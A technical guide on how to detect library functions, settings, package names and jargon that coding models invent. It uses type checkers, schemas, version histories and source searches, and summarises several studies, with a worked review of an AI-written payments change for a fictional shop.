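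To find these mistakes, type checkers need information about the library's functions and the parameters each one takes. Some libraries include this information, and others rely on separate files called stubs. If mypy finds neither, it reports an error. A project can suppress that error, but mypy will then accept any name from the library, including `post_json`. By default, mypy also skips the body of any function that has no type annotations.

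Two commands look inside the installed package directly:

```
python -c "import requests; print(hasattr(requests, 'post_json'))"
python -c "import inspect, requests; print(inspect.signature(requests.post))"
```

Importing a package runs its code, so it's safer to check the package itself first. The `hasattr` command prints `False`, but this can be misleading if the name belongs to a module inside the package, because Python may not have loaded that module yet. Importing the module by its full name shows whether it exists.

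The `inspect` command prints a list of parameters such as `(url, data=None, json=None, **kwargs)`. Here `**kwargs` means that the function accepts any other named parameter and passes it on, so the list doesn't rule out `retries`. A function deeper inside `requests` rejects any name that isn't one of its parameters, so running the line raises a `TypeError` before the program contacts the warehouse.

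Tests often replace the package with a stand-in to avoid sending real orders, and such a test can miss both mistakes. Python's usual stand-in, `Mock`, accepts any function name, so a test that calls `post_json` passes. With the option `autospec=True`, the stand-in has only the real package's functions, so the call to `post_json` fails. But it also copies the real function's `**kwargs`, so it still accepts `retries`. A test that runs the real package against a small local server catches both mistakes.

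### How much static analysis catches

Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how many invented library features static analysis can find in Python code. They tested mypy, Pyright and a grammar built automatically from the libraries' documentation. The grammar is a set of rules for what may follow a library's name. Six models wrote the code: Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen 3 8B). They were answering questions from three benchmarks that require libraries (DS-1000, Odex and BigCodeBench).

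According to the study's summary, the models used nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses. The detailed results suggest that these are percentages of failed responses, not of all responses. For example, 8.1% matches the share of GPT-4's failures on DS-1000 that involved such features. Gemma's code failed on 49.4% of BigCodeBench questions, and 44.9% of those failures involved nonexistent features, which is 22.2% of all its responses. Across the three small models and three benchmarks, the share of all responses ranged from 5.4% to 22.2%. The count also includes every `TypeError`, even though some come from passing the wrong kind of data to a real function.

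Pyright flagged 14% to 85% of the programs with these errors, depending on the model and benchmark. Mypy flagged 3% to 70%, and the grammar flagged 6% to 20%. The researchers also asked OpenAI's o3-mini whether each program would run, and it caught 2% to 78%. Pyright also raised false alarms. Only 28% of the programs it flagged among GPT-3.5's answers to BigCodeBench failed.

A tool can flag a faulty program for an unrelated reason, so these figures overstate how often it finds the invented name. The researchers therefore examined 600 failures by hand, 200 from each benchmark, and judged which ones static analysis could plausibly catch.

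| Benchmark | Problems | Libraries | Mypy or Pyright flagged the program | They flagged it for the right reason | Static analysis could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 1,000 | 7 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 945 | 79 | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 139 | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column shows the upper limit, and the tools fell well short of it. They would have to track each value through the program more carefully to get closer. For example, in pandas, a package for working with tables, selecting one column can produce a different type of object from selecting two, and a function that exists for one type may not exist for the other.

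Some errors above the ceiling depend on data that isn't available to the tool. For example, code that takes the first row of a filtered table fails only if no rows are left. Other failures had more to do with the benchmarks than with the checkers. Some questions called for a function that handles a "dataset" without specifying a table or an array, and some of the benchmarks' tests contained mistakes. Unclear questions caused about a third of the examined failures in Odex and BigCodeBench but only 1% in DS-1000. The ceiling might therefore be somewhat higher for a project with clear requirements and working tests.

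These models are old, so their error rates are out of date. The method's limits remain because they come from Python and its libraries. A value's type can depend on what happens while the program runs, and type information is often incomplete. For example, NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list, but the type stubs didn't include this requirement, so neither checker reported an error when a model passed it a list of pairs.

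Even a perfect check of names would miss most incorrect code. *CodeTD* (2026) reports that logical errors account for about 78% of incorrect code from modern models. Such code doesn't do what the prompt asked, even if every name in it is real.

Code may still be wrong after a change removes the error message. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues had o3-mini repair programs using Pyright's reports, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 answers that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that solved the problem rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. If an agent replaces `post_json` because Pyright flagged it, somebody still has to check that the new function does what the code needs.

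A clean result from a type checker doesn't prove that every name is real, but type checkers are still worth running on every change. In this study, Mypy took about a second per program and Pyright about two and a half.

### Checking a snippet against the documentation

Type checkers work best on a complete project, but people often have only a fragment, such as an answer copied from a chatbot. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks Java fragments against the official Android documentation, and tests it on code that moves an app from an outdated Android function to its replacement.

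Two open models, Qwen2.5 and Codestral, each attempted 51 of these moves from an old function to a new one. The prompt named the new function, so the models only had to write the code around it. In one case, the old function took a number for the type of sound, while the new one needed an object that the app had to build first. One model tried to build it with `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, a constant that doesn't exist. It also called `setStreamType`, which belongs to another part of Android.

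The Inspector catches both kinds of mistake. It splits the fragment into names and looks up the constants and classes in a table made from the documentation. For a chain of calls such as `player.settings().volume()`, it finds the type of `player` and checks that this type has a `settings` function. It then looks up what `settings` returns and checks that the result has a `volume` function.

Qwen2.5 got 32 of the 51 moves wrong, and 26 of those contained at least one invented name. Codestral got 36 wrong, 21 of them with invented names. The researchers compared the Inspector with a language model judge, GPT-5 mini, which had to identify the invented name and not just report an error.

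| Checker | Code from | Alarms that were correct | Invented names found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination Inspector | Qwen2.5 | 100% | 73% |
| Hallucination Inspector | Codestral | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5 | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | Codestral | 50% | 56% |

Similarity to a correct answer did not help identify code with invented names. On a common measure of code similarity, Qwen2.5's fragments with invented names had a median score of 0.84, and those without had a median of 0.83 and an average of 0.81.

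The test was small and used only one judge, a cheap model that was given the old and new function signatures but not the full documentation. A stronger model that can look names up might do much better. The Inspector also missed real function names used with the wrong parameters and errors in callbacks, which are functions that an app supplies for Android to call later. Looking up names could not have caught 6 of Qwen2.5's wrong answers and 15 of Codestral's, because they contained no invented names. A Java compiler would reject the invented names in the sound example, so building the whole app is the better first check for anyone who can do it.

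### Settings that programs ignore

A call to a nonexistent function fails when it runs, but a nonexistent setting may do nothing. In *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025) asked several models to turn written password rules into `pwquality.conf`, a Linux file that controls which passwords people may choose. Some models invented settings such as `check_userpass`. Linux ignored these and applied the valid settings.

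The researchers therefore treated a file with invented settings as equivalent to the same file without them. This matches how Linux behaves, but the person who asked for the rule may believe it's in force. For example, if a model writes `min_symbols = 2` and no such setting exists, people can still choose passwords without symbols.

`minlen`, a real setting for minimum length, caused a different problem when its value was text instead of a number. Linux rejected the first password change. On the next attempt, it ignored the whole file and used its default rules.

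GPT-4o mini and o3-mini invented fewer than one setting per file on average, and Cohere's model invented the most. Giving the models a link to the official documentation reduced the number of invented settings for three of them and increased it for three others. All of these models are old, but newer ones could make the same mistake, and Linux should handle a setting invented by a newer model the same way.

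Other kinds of name can fail just as quietly. The invented examples below are for the shop:

| Kind of name | Invented example | What happens | A way to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration key | `testpath`, instead of `testpaths`, for the test program pytest | pytest prints a warning and looks for tests in the current folder | Run pytest with `--strict-config` |
| Environment variable | `REQUESTS_TIMEOUT=10` | `requests` never reads it, and may wait indefinitely for a reply | Search the package's source for the name |
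| Command-line flag | `--resend-limit 3` | Most programs stop with an error, but some discard flags they don't know | In Python, use `parse_args`, not `parse_known_args` |
| HTTP header, a labelled line sent with a web request | `Send-Once: true` | The warehouse's server ignores it and may send two parcels | Send the same test order twice |
| Text used to look something up | `settings.get("resend_limt", 3)` | Python finds no such entry and returns 3 | Write `settings["resend_limit"]`, which fails if the entry is missing |

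If the source code isn't available, you can test a setting by giving it an impossible value, such as a folder that doesn't exist, in a test copy of the project. A program that reads the setting will usually report an error or behave differently. If nothing changes, the name may be invented, or the program may be reading its settings from another file.

A project can also make its own settings strict. Suppose that all of the shop's environment variables begin with `SHOP_`. This check compares them with a list of known names and stops the program if any are unknown or missing:

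```python
import os

KNOWN = {"SHOP_WAREHOUSE_URL", "SHOP_RESEND_LIMIT"}

def check_settings():
    given = {name for name in os.environ if name.startswith("SHOP_")}
    unknown = given - KNOWN
    missing = KNOWN - given
    if unknown or missing:
        raise SystemExit(f"Unknown: {unknown}. Missing: {missing}.")
```

If an agent sets `SHOP_RETRY_LIMIT`, the shop now won't start. The prefix matters because many of a computer's environment variables belong to other programs. The check has to run before the shop accepts orders, or the error may appear during an order.

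For configuration files, a schema does the same job by listing the permitted names and the type of value each one takes. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models corrected files for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. The researchers checked every corrected file against the official schemas. However, the common JSON Schema format allows unknown names unless the schema contains `"additionalProperties": false`. Without that line, a file containing an invented setting can pass.

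Most measurements of invented settings come from Terraform, a program that creates servers and storage from text files. Its `terraform validate` command checks the names in a file against a schema. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, asked seven models to write files that set up Amazon's cloud services. For the three commercial models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.6% to 85.3% of the files passed. The remaining 15% to 21% is an upper limit on the share containing an invented name that the command could detect, because files can also fail for other reasons.

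A file that passes the check may still have poor settings. Even when Claude Opus 4 had detailed security instructions, only 23.1% of its valid files passed every test in Checkov, a security scanner.

Information about the available settings seems to help models a lot. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) used 458 Terraform tasks. With no extra information, 27.1% of the results both passed the technical checks and did what the task asked. With organised facts about Terraform's settings, 62.6% did. In the same study, only 59% of the original benchmark's own reference answers passed `terraform plan`, which works out what Terraform would create, so a failed check is a reason to investigate a name but doesn't prove that a model invented it.

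### Names from another version

Some names that look invented used to be real. `tf.Session` was the normal way to run a calculation in the first version of TensorFlow, and older versions of scikit-learn included `sklearn.externals.joblib`, but Miranda-Pena and colleagues give both as examples of imaginary features. Programmers use the term "version drift" when code relies on a feature that the library has since removed or that exists only in a newer release. The error message can be the same as for an invented name, but the fix is different because a removed feature often has an official replacement.

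*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) distinguished invented names from established ones by recording which features exist in 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three popular Python libraries. It used both the official documentation and the installed packages, since neither was enough alone. For example, PyTorch had included `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, but the documentation didn't list it until July 2024.

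The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on functions that had changed between versions. The researchers told the model which version to use but gave it no tools and no time to reason.

| What the model wrote | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real function, but the wrong one | 5.1% | 13.0% | 8.4% |
| A function from another version | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| A function found in no version | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
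| A parameter from another version | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| A parameter found in no version | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.4% |

Drift was rare for functions and a little more common for parameters. When the model had to list all of a function's parameters from memory, 4.0% to 6.3% of them came from another version. The most common mistake in choosing a function was to pick a real but wrong one, which a type checker will often accept.

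Across the models tested, describing the function in the prompt improved the results, but stating the version didn't. An agent can look inside the installed package, but Cipollone and colleagues argue that it will do this only if it notices it might be wrong.

Drift is a bigger problem for libraries that change quickly. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, tested 17 models on Qiskit, a package for programming quantum computers. They asked for code for versions 0.43, 1.3 and 2.0, and ran every answer in all three. When GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex, wrote code for version 1.3, 25.3% of it passed in that version and 69.3% passed in version 2.0. The model had often written for the newer release despite the instruction.

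The test counted even working code as a failure if it triggered a warning that a feature was outdated. More than half of Claude Opus 4.7's failures were of this kind. A maintainer can leave such code in place for a while, but the feature may disappear in the next major release. Running Python with `-W error::DeprecationWarning` turns these warnings into errors, so a test run will find them.

Giving a model the new documentation doesn't always solve the problem. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older models descriptions of 270 recent changes to Python libraries. Among the answers that tried to use the changed feature, 42.55% ran. Adding the full documentation raised that share to 66.36%.

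To tell drift from invention, start with the version that the project really uses. This command shows what is installed:

```
python -m pip show requests
```

The installed version should match the version in the project's dependency files. If it doesn't, the code may work on one computer and fail on another. Type stubs can also describe a different version from the installed one, but the installed package determines how the program behaves.

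If the name is missing from the installed version, the library's release notes may show whether it exists in another one. For example, `requests.exceptions.JSONDecodeError` is real but was only added in version 2.27. If the notes are incomplete, running `git log -S` with the name in a copy of the library's repository shows the commits that added or removed it. Trying another version in a separate Python environment can confirm the result without changing the project.

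| Where the name exists | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| In the installed version | The name is real | Check that it does what the code needs |
| Only in older versions | The library removed or renamed it | Use the replacement given in the release notes |
| Only in newer versions | The project is behind | Upgrade the library, or use the older way of doing the same thing |
| In no version | The name is probably invented | Find a real feature that does the job, or write the missing function |

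The shop's `retries=3` belongs in the last row. `requests` supports repeated attempts, but through a separate object called an adapter, whose parameter is `max_retries`. Passing `max_retries` to `requests.post` would raise the same `TypeError` as before, so the corrected code has to set it on the adapter, as the documentation shows.

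## How to check technical and domain terms

A type checker can confirm that `requests.post` exists, but no program can confirm that "clique" is the right word for a group of products. Checking words in comments, class names and design documents requires searching written sources and sometimes asking people. The search has to find a meaning that fits the code, because a word that is easy to find, such as "clique" or "hash", can still be wrong.

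### Where to look, in order

It's quickest to start with the sources closest to the code and move outwards.

1. The project's glossary and older documents. Look for a sentence that explains the word. "Echo budget" may appear in a comment, a setting and a test without anyone having explained it. Documents from before the project used agents are the most useful, because a model can't have added the word to them. If the glossary defines a word that also has a well-known outside meaning, keep searching. An entry that defined "hash" as base64 text would still mislead new readers.

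2. People who know the domain. For the shop, these are the warehouse staff, the accountant and whoever handles refunds. Ask what they call a thing, not whether they know the word in the code. In the experiments that Brennan describes, people nearly always adopted a computer's term once it had asked whether they meant it. Someone who normally says "packing list" may therefore say yes to "Is this the manifest?" Write the answer down, since a later reader can't look up a conversation.

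3. Standards and official documentation. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 is a vocabulary of software engineering with 5,381 definitions, and it draws on 141 other standards. Smaller glossaries cover software testing (ISTQB) and requirements (CPRE). Standards help most with words that people confuse. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, give "verification" and "validation" as one example, and "fault", "failure" and "error" as another. For a shipping term, the delivery company's documentation is a better place to look.

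4. Textbooks and papers. Books on programming methods contain many terms that are too informal for a standard, and they usually give an example along with the definition.

5. The wider web. Slang may appear only in mailing lists, blogs and online dictionaries. Put the phrase in quotation marks, add a word for the field, and try other spellings.

Two independent sources that agree on a term's meaning are a reasonable minimum for calling it established. Sources are independent if different people chose to use the word, even if they all learned it from the same book. Copies of one text count once. The instructions for agents to run `react-codeshift` in 237 repositories all came from a single AI-written change, so they count as one unreliable source.

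Sources from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are preferable, because models have written many web pages since then. A page that uses "echo budget" in 2026 may have got the phrase from a model. Books and mailing lists have more reliable dates than blog posts, which can be edited years later. Some real terms are newer, such as "slopsquatting", which could hardly have existed before language models invented package names. For a recent term, it helps to find the person who introduced it and other named people who discuss it.

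A failed search doesn't prove that a model invented the term. When Jung and Gonen rechecked some of their made-up terms, a web search suggested that 4.6% existed after all and 6.9% had a variant in use. One of their invented terms, "constantflow element", differs from "constant flow element" only by a space. If the search finds nothing, it makes sense for the project to explain or replace the word, whoever coined it.

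### Why the number of hits misleads

The number of search results for a word doesn't show how many pages use it as a programming term, or what they mean by it. The software consultancy Test Double (2023) reported that Google gave 37.6 million results for a question about coding seams, and that references to sewing soon appeared among them.

Hit counts can be too high for other reasons. Search engines estimate large totals instead of counting them, and those totals include copies of the same page. "Echo" and "budget" are both common words, so a search for "echo budget" without the quotation marks would return many pages about sound and money.

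An established term can have few search results. A phrase from hospital logistics might appear in one handbook and a dozen manuals, most of which aren't on the public web. One page from that handbook that uses the phrase is better evidence that it's established than a large number of search results nobody has read.

### Five words traced to their sources

Programmers may suspect that a model invented any of the next five words. Three are established, one is real but easy to misuse, and one has no source.

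**Seam.** The usual source is Michael Feathers's chapter *The Seam Model* (2004), from his book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*. He defines a seam as a place where you can change what a program does without editing the code in that place. Every seam also has an "enabling point", where you choose between one behaviour and another. The shop could create a seam like this:

```python
def send_kitbag(kitbag, post=requests.post):
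    return post(WAREHOUSE_URL, json=kitbag.items)
```

The call to `post` is a seam, because a test can supply a harmless stand-in without changing the function. The enabling point is wherever the test calls `send_kitbag`. Feathers gives a counterexample from a spreadsheet program, in which a function creates a cell and then recalculates it. Nobody can change which recalculation runs without editing that function, so the call isn't a seam.

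Other developers adopted the word in the same sense, which is enough to call it established. Needham quoted the definition in *Seams* (2009) and applied it to code beyond testing. Wirfs-Brock repeated the definition and the enabling point in an article on designing code for tests.

8th Light's *Framework Seams* uses "seam" in a second sense, for a place where ownership passes from an outside library to the application's developer, which it describes as completely separate from Feathers's idea. In that sense, there is a seam wherever the shop's code meets `requests`, whether or not a test can replace anything there. Someone who checked only that the word appears would wrongly count this article as support for Feathers's meaning. If a comment calls `shop/refunds.py` "the seam between orders and payments", the reader has to find out whether the author meant a replaceable part, a change of ownership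 or just something in the middle.

Outside engineering, **blast radius** means the distance from an explosion within which it does damage. Engineers use it to mean how much else is harmed when one thing fails. Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately causing faults in a running system to see whether it can withstand them. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in March 2019, uses "Minimize Blast Radius" as the heading for its advice on limiting the harm to customers. *Chaos Engineering* (Rosenthal and Jones, 2020) uses the phrase in the same way, but it refers to those principles, so it isn't a fully independent source.

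Amazon is a separate source for the term "blast radius". DSHR's Blog's *Blast Radius* (2021) quotes a news report on a December 2020 talk by an Amazon executive. Amazon's backup power supplies had been so large that they needed their own room, and a failure there could affect a lot of equipment. Amazon reduced the blast radius by putting a small supply in every rack. The report explains the phrase as the extent of an incident's impact. A 2025 presentation by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, defines it as the maximum impact that a failure might have.

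The two explanations differ slightly, since one covers damage that happened and the other covers damage that could happen. Some programmers also use the phrase for the number of places a code change affects. A comment such as "keeps the blast radius to one warehouse" is clear enough under any of these meanings if it also mentions what might fail.

A search for "**footgun**" could miss an exchange on the mailing list for developers of the database PostgreSQL, where the word is spelled with a hyphen. In *A new take on the foot-gun meme*, Lane wrote about someone who had compared a risky practice to using a loaded shotgun as a golf club. Treat's reply (2008), dated July 1, quotes Lane's message from the day before. Calling the foot-gun a "meme" suggests that the list's readers already knew it.

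Neither message explains *footgun*, but Wiktionary defines it as a feature likely to make programmers shoot themselves in the foot, and quotes programming books from 2015 and 2017.

*Footguns and rakestomping*, a July 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, described "footgun" as a neologism. A commenter replied that programmers had used the word since the 1990s but couldn't find any proof, so the earliest date a reviewer can cite from these sources is 2008. The linguist had taken a word at least 17 years old for a new one, and a reviewer could make the same mistake.

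In graph theory, the mathematics of points and the links between them, a **clique** is a set of points in which every pair is linked (Black, 2007, *clique*, in an online dictionary from the US standards agency NIST). The mathematical use goes back to 1949, when researchers used cliques to model groups of people who all know each other.

Suppose the shop's agent calls any group of related products a clique. Customers often buy a tent with a lantern, and a lantern with batteries, but they rarely buy a tent with batteries. The three products are related, but they aren't a clique, because one of the three pairs is missing. The requirement soon becomes strict as groups grow. A group of n products has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six products need all 15 links. This function tests a group:

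```python
from itertools import combinations

def is_clique(products, often_together):
    return all(
        frozenset(pair) in often_together
        for pair in combinations(products, 2)
    )
```

`often_together` is a set of pairs, each stored as a `frozenset` so that the order of the two products doesn't matter. If the shop's groups fail the test, a colleague who knows graph theory might still trust the name "clique" and offer a discount on any two products in a group, including the tent and the batteries.

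In code about links between products, a programmer is likely to think of graphs and read "clique" as the mathematical term, though the agent may have meant the ordinary English word for a close group of people. The ordinary meaning would be a reasonable reading in a comment about customers who always shop together. The name `product_group` avoids this ambiguity.

Suppose an agent writes `KRW_LIMIT = 30` in the code that resends orders. A web search finds plenty of pages about KRW, the standard code for the South Korean won. The pages all give that meaning, and many are older than ChatGPT, but none of them explains the line. The warehouse staff don't know the abbreviation either.

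The project's history may still explain `KRW`. Running `git log -S "KRW"` might lead to a commit whose message mentions a "kitbag resend window", the number of minutes during which the shop may resend a parcel's contents. The reader would then know what the agent meant, but `KRW` would still be a poor name, because few readers of the code would search old commit messages. If the message had no such phrase, the reader would have to guess the meaning.

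An invented abbreviation is harder to check than an invented phrase. There are only 17,576 three-letter combinations, and organisations, airports and currencies use many of them, so a search will usually find something. The result counts only if the abbreviation's full form fits the code. In an online shop, someone could easily misread an invented `KRW_LIMIT = 30` as a limit of 30 won on orders.

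### Jargon or useful precision?

A word can be established and still be a poor choice. In August 2026, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued about this after someone posted a page charting words that have become more common in proposed code changes. The page's author cautioned that it shows a group of words spreading together and doesn't track Claude's habits directly.

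One user called "seam" a cop-out for people or models that can't think of anything more descriptive, compared it to "middle thing", and advised naming a part by what it does. Others replied that the term comes from Feathers and predates language models by 20 years. They were right about its origin, but the complaint was that the term isn't descriptive. In many code comments, "the function that sends orders" would be more informative than "the seam".

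Another user said that "seam" had become their company's standard word for a boundary between systems and had even entered job descriptions. This is looser than Feathers's meaning. According to Test Double, the boundary with an outside service exists whatever you do, while the seam is the layer you add so that tests can replace the service.

The discussion's best case for precision was "byte-identical". A user had asked Claude to replace it with a simpler word, such as "duplicate", and Claude refused because the two don't mean the same thing. Claude had a point, since two files might list the same order with the fields arranged differently. A shop would call them duplicates, but a program that compares files byte by byte would treat them as different.

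Yuntian Deng makes a broader version of this argument in the University of Waterloo's *What is “Claudish”?*, where he explains that Claude can draw on exact terms from more technical communities than any one person is likely to know. He says people who learn the style can understand an agent's output immediately instead of asking for a simpler version. But he finds that the density makes the text surprisingly hard for people who haven't spent much time with coding agents, and they may well include the code's maintainer.

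Since these are opinions, not measurements, a team has to judge each word for itself. It helps to replace the word with a plainer one and see what meaning the sentence loses.

| Word | Plain replacement | What the replacement loses |
|---|---|---|
| seam (Feathers's sense) | boundary | The fact that you can change the behaviour without editing that place |
| byte-identical | duplicate | The fact that every byte matches |
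| spike (a task meant to answer a question) | experiment | The idea that nobody intends to ship the code |
| blast radius | what else would fail | Almost nothing |
| footgun | easy to misuse | Some humour |
| load-bearing | required | Nothing, and neither word explains what depends on the thing |

"Load-bearing" drew a lot of irritation in the discussion. One user said they had never heard it in programming before Claude Opus. Another objected that it lets a writer avoid explaining what something is needed for. Replacing "this field is load-bearing" with "this field is required" would only improve the style, whereas "the warehouse rejects parcels without this field" gives the next maintainer something to check.

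If the replacement loses something that matters, the technical word is worth keeping, with a short explanation where it first appears. The explanation takes a second or two to read, and it saves readers who don't know the word from looking it up.

### Why a model's verdict is weak evidence

Asking a model whether a definition is right would be much faster than searching. In July 2026, Ejaz and colleagues published a test of how well this works. They tried to make a false version of each definition in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. A program deleted a phrase from 2,678 of the definitions. For example, the standard defines "hyperparameter" as a variable that determines how a neural network is built and trained, and the false version no longer mentioned a neural network. In another 1,940, the program swapped words for related ones, such as "relation" for "terms". The researchers dropped the remaining 763,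 mostly because they were too short for either method. This left 4,618 correct definitions and 4,618 false ones.

Five models then judged every definition as true or false and explained why. One of them, GPT-5.2, did so with and without a separate reasoning stage before its answer. The last column below averages the other two. A model that rejected every definition would score 50%.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
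|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56.3% |

Ejaz and colleagues found that every model except Opus 4.6 rejected most of the definitions it saw, including the correct ones. A high score for catching mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell a good definition from a bad one. They had expected models to recognise correct definitions from their training data and overlook subtle mistakes.

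Opus 4.6 was more lenient, rejecting 83.2% of the definitions with swapped words but only 48.4% of those with a missing phrase. For example, "demand paging" means moving pages of data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when a program needs them. Opus accepted a false version that left out "to main storage", and its explanation mentioned main memory anyway. The model had filled the gap from its own knowledge. It could also accept an incomplete entry in a project's glossary, which a new developer would have to understand without that knowledge.

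The explanations, of which the researchers read 200 from each model, were often unreliable too. When a model rejected a correct definition, its explanation was also wrong in 86% to 98% of cases, for every model except GPT-5.2 with reasoning. That model's explanations were mostly coherent, but it applied stricter criteria to definitions than the standard does. A model's detailed criticism of a glossary entry may therefore be made up.

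These results are harder to interpret because the prompt, as printed in the study, doesn't name the term being defined. It contains the question "Is this technical definition correct?" and the definition, so a model had to judge the definition of "hyperparameter", for example, without seeing the word. Almost any coherent description correctly defines something, but a reviewer would need to know whether it defines the term in question. Models might accept more correct definitions and notice more missing phrases if they knew the term.

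Some of the false definitions are also debatable. Every model missed the same 69, and 62 of those had a phrase removed. For example, the definition of "conversational" described an interaction that resembles a human dialogue but no longer specified that it was between a user and a system. Ejaz and colleagues admit that people would find such omissions hard to spot.

The study gave the models no web search or project files and used only one wording of the prompt. Several newer models have appeared since. It tested only definitions of real terms, so it can't show whether models recognise terms that don't exist. PhantomBench covers that question, but not for software.

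### What a flag is worth

The percentages are easier to judge with a concrete list. Suppose a project's glossary has 100 definitions, of which 80 are correct and 20 are false, and the models perform as they did in the study. GPT-5.2 without reasoning would reject 83.7% of the correct definitions, which is about 67, and 96.2% of the false ones, which is about 19. It would flag about 86 definitions, so the share of flags that are right is:

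19 / (19 + 67) = 22%

A reviewer who picks a definition at random has a 20% chance of finding a false one. Picking from the definitions the model flagged raises that chance to only 22%.

| Out of 80 correct and 20 false definitions | GPT-5.2 without reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct definitions flagged | 67 | 20 |
| False definitions flagged | 19 | 13 |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 38% |
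| False definitions accepted | 1 | 7 |

Opus 4.6 would produce a shorter and better list, but it would miss seven of the 20 false definitions. An acceptance from GPT-5.2 is more informative than a rejection, since about 13 of the 14 definitions it accepts are correct. Skipping those 14 would save little work, because somebody would still have to check the other 86.

The 80/20 split is only an example. In a more accurate glossary, with five false definitions out of 100, about 6% of GPT-5.2's flags would be right.

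A model trained for a particular field may be better or worse than a general model at recognizing made-up terms in that field. Jung and Gonen tested small specialist models on made-up terms from their own fields. Google's medical model MedGemma treated the terms as real in 47.2% of answers, compared with 90.1% for the general model it is based on. But the legal model SaulLM did so in 89.7% of answers, compared with 63.8% for its general counterpart.

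Even an answer that declines to explain a term can mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 such answers and found that 11 contained a false claim about something related. Models also sometimes explained a similar real term in place of the made-up one, without mentioning the change. A maintainer who asks about "echo budget" could get an accurate account of error budgets and think the two are the same.

Models are more useful for finding sources than for judging whether a term is established. A maintainer can ask an agent with web search who used a term, in what publication and when, and then open the source to see whether it contains the word and whether the meaning fits the code. This also catches citations to books that don't exist. For "seam", a good answer would lead to Feathers's chapter.

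## Reviewing one AI-written change, name by name

The example below is made up, but the packages, library features and payments terms used to check the code are real. A shop currently charges customers at checkout. It asks a coding agent to reserve the money at checkout instead, collect it when the order leaves the warehouse, and refund customers whose parcels come back. The agent adds about 200 lines to the shop's payments service, which uses the card processor Stripe, and all the automated tests pass.

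Ten names are left on the reviewer's list. One is `pystripe`, a new line in `requirements.txt`. The other nine appear in this shortened extract:

```python
import requests
from schwifty import IBAN
from stripe import StripeClient

CGW_DAYS = 6

client = StripeClient(STRIPE_KEY, max_network_retries=2)
warehouse = requests.Session()
warehouse.timeout = 10

def collect_payment(order):
    client.v1.payment_intents.capture(order.payment_intent)
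    order.settled_at = datetime.now(timezone.utc)

def refund_kitbag(kitbag, buyer):
    if kitbag.is_stray:
        return contact(buyer)
    client.v1.payment_intents.refund(
        kitbag.order.payment_intent, {"amount": kitbag.price}
    )

def save_reference(kitbag, refund):
    card = refund.destination_details.card
    if card.reference_type == "acquirer_reference_number":
        kitbag.refund_arn = card.reference
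```

A payment intent is Stripe's record of one payment, from checkout onwards.

| Name | Check | Result | Kind of name | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pystripe` | Registry page | Removes streaks from microscope images | Misapplied term | Remove |
| `schwifty` | Registry page and documentation | Checks bank account numbers | Established term | Keep |
| `max_network_retries` | Stripe's documentation | A real option of `StripeClient` | Established term | Keep |
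| `payment_intents.refund` | Source code of the installed version | No such method | False reference | Remove |
| `warehouse.timeout` | Type checker, then a slow test server | `requests` ignores it | False reference | Remove |
| `settled_at` | Payments glossary and Stripe's documentation | Settlement happens days after this line runs | Misapplied term | Rename to `captured_at` |
| `refund_arn` | Two payment companies' documentation | Both use ARN with this meaning | Established term | Keep |
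| `buyer` | Search of the project | Always holds a `Customer` | Undefined coinage | Rename to `customer` |
| `CGW_DAYS` | Project, commit messages, colleagues | No explanation | Undefined coinage | Rename to `REAUTHORIZE_AFTER_DAYS` |
| `is_stray` | Glossary, then warehouse staff | Nobody has a word for this | Undefined coinage | Define "stray kitbag" |

### Packages and library features

According to its PyPI page, `pystripe` is an image-processing package maintained by members of an MIT laboratory. It has a real purpose and identifiable maintainers, so a reviewer who checked only those points might approve it. The payments service already lists Stripe's real package, `stripe`, and no file imports `pystripe`, so deleting the `pystripe` line is enough.

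`schwifty` is the right package, although its name sounds much less plausible than `pystripe`. The shop needs it for customers who want their refund by bank transfer. According to its documentation, `schwifty` checks the format and check digits of International Bank Account Numbers (IBANs).

`max_network_retries` is a real option in Stripe's package, but it also needed checking because the shop's agent had earlier invented a `retries` parameter for `requests`. Repeating a payment request could charge someone twice, but Stripe explains that its package attaches a key to each request to make retries safe.

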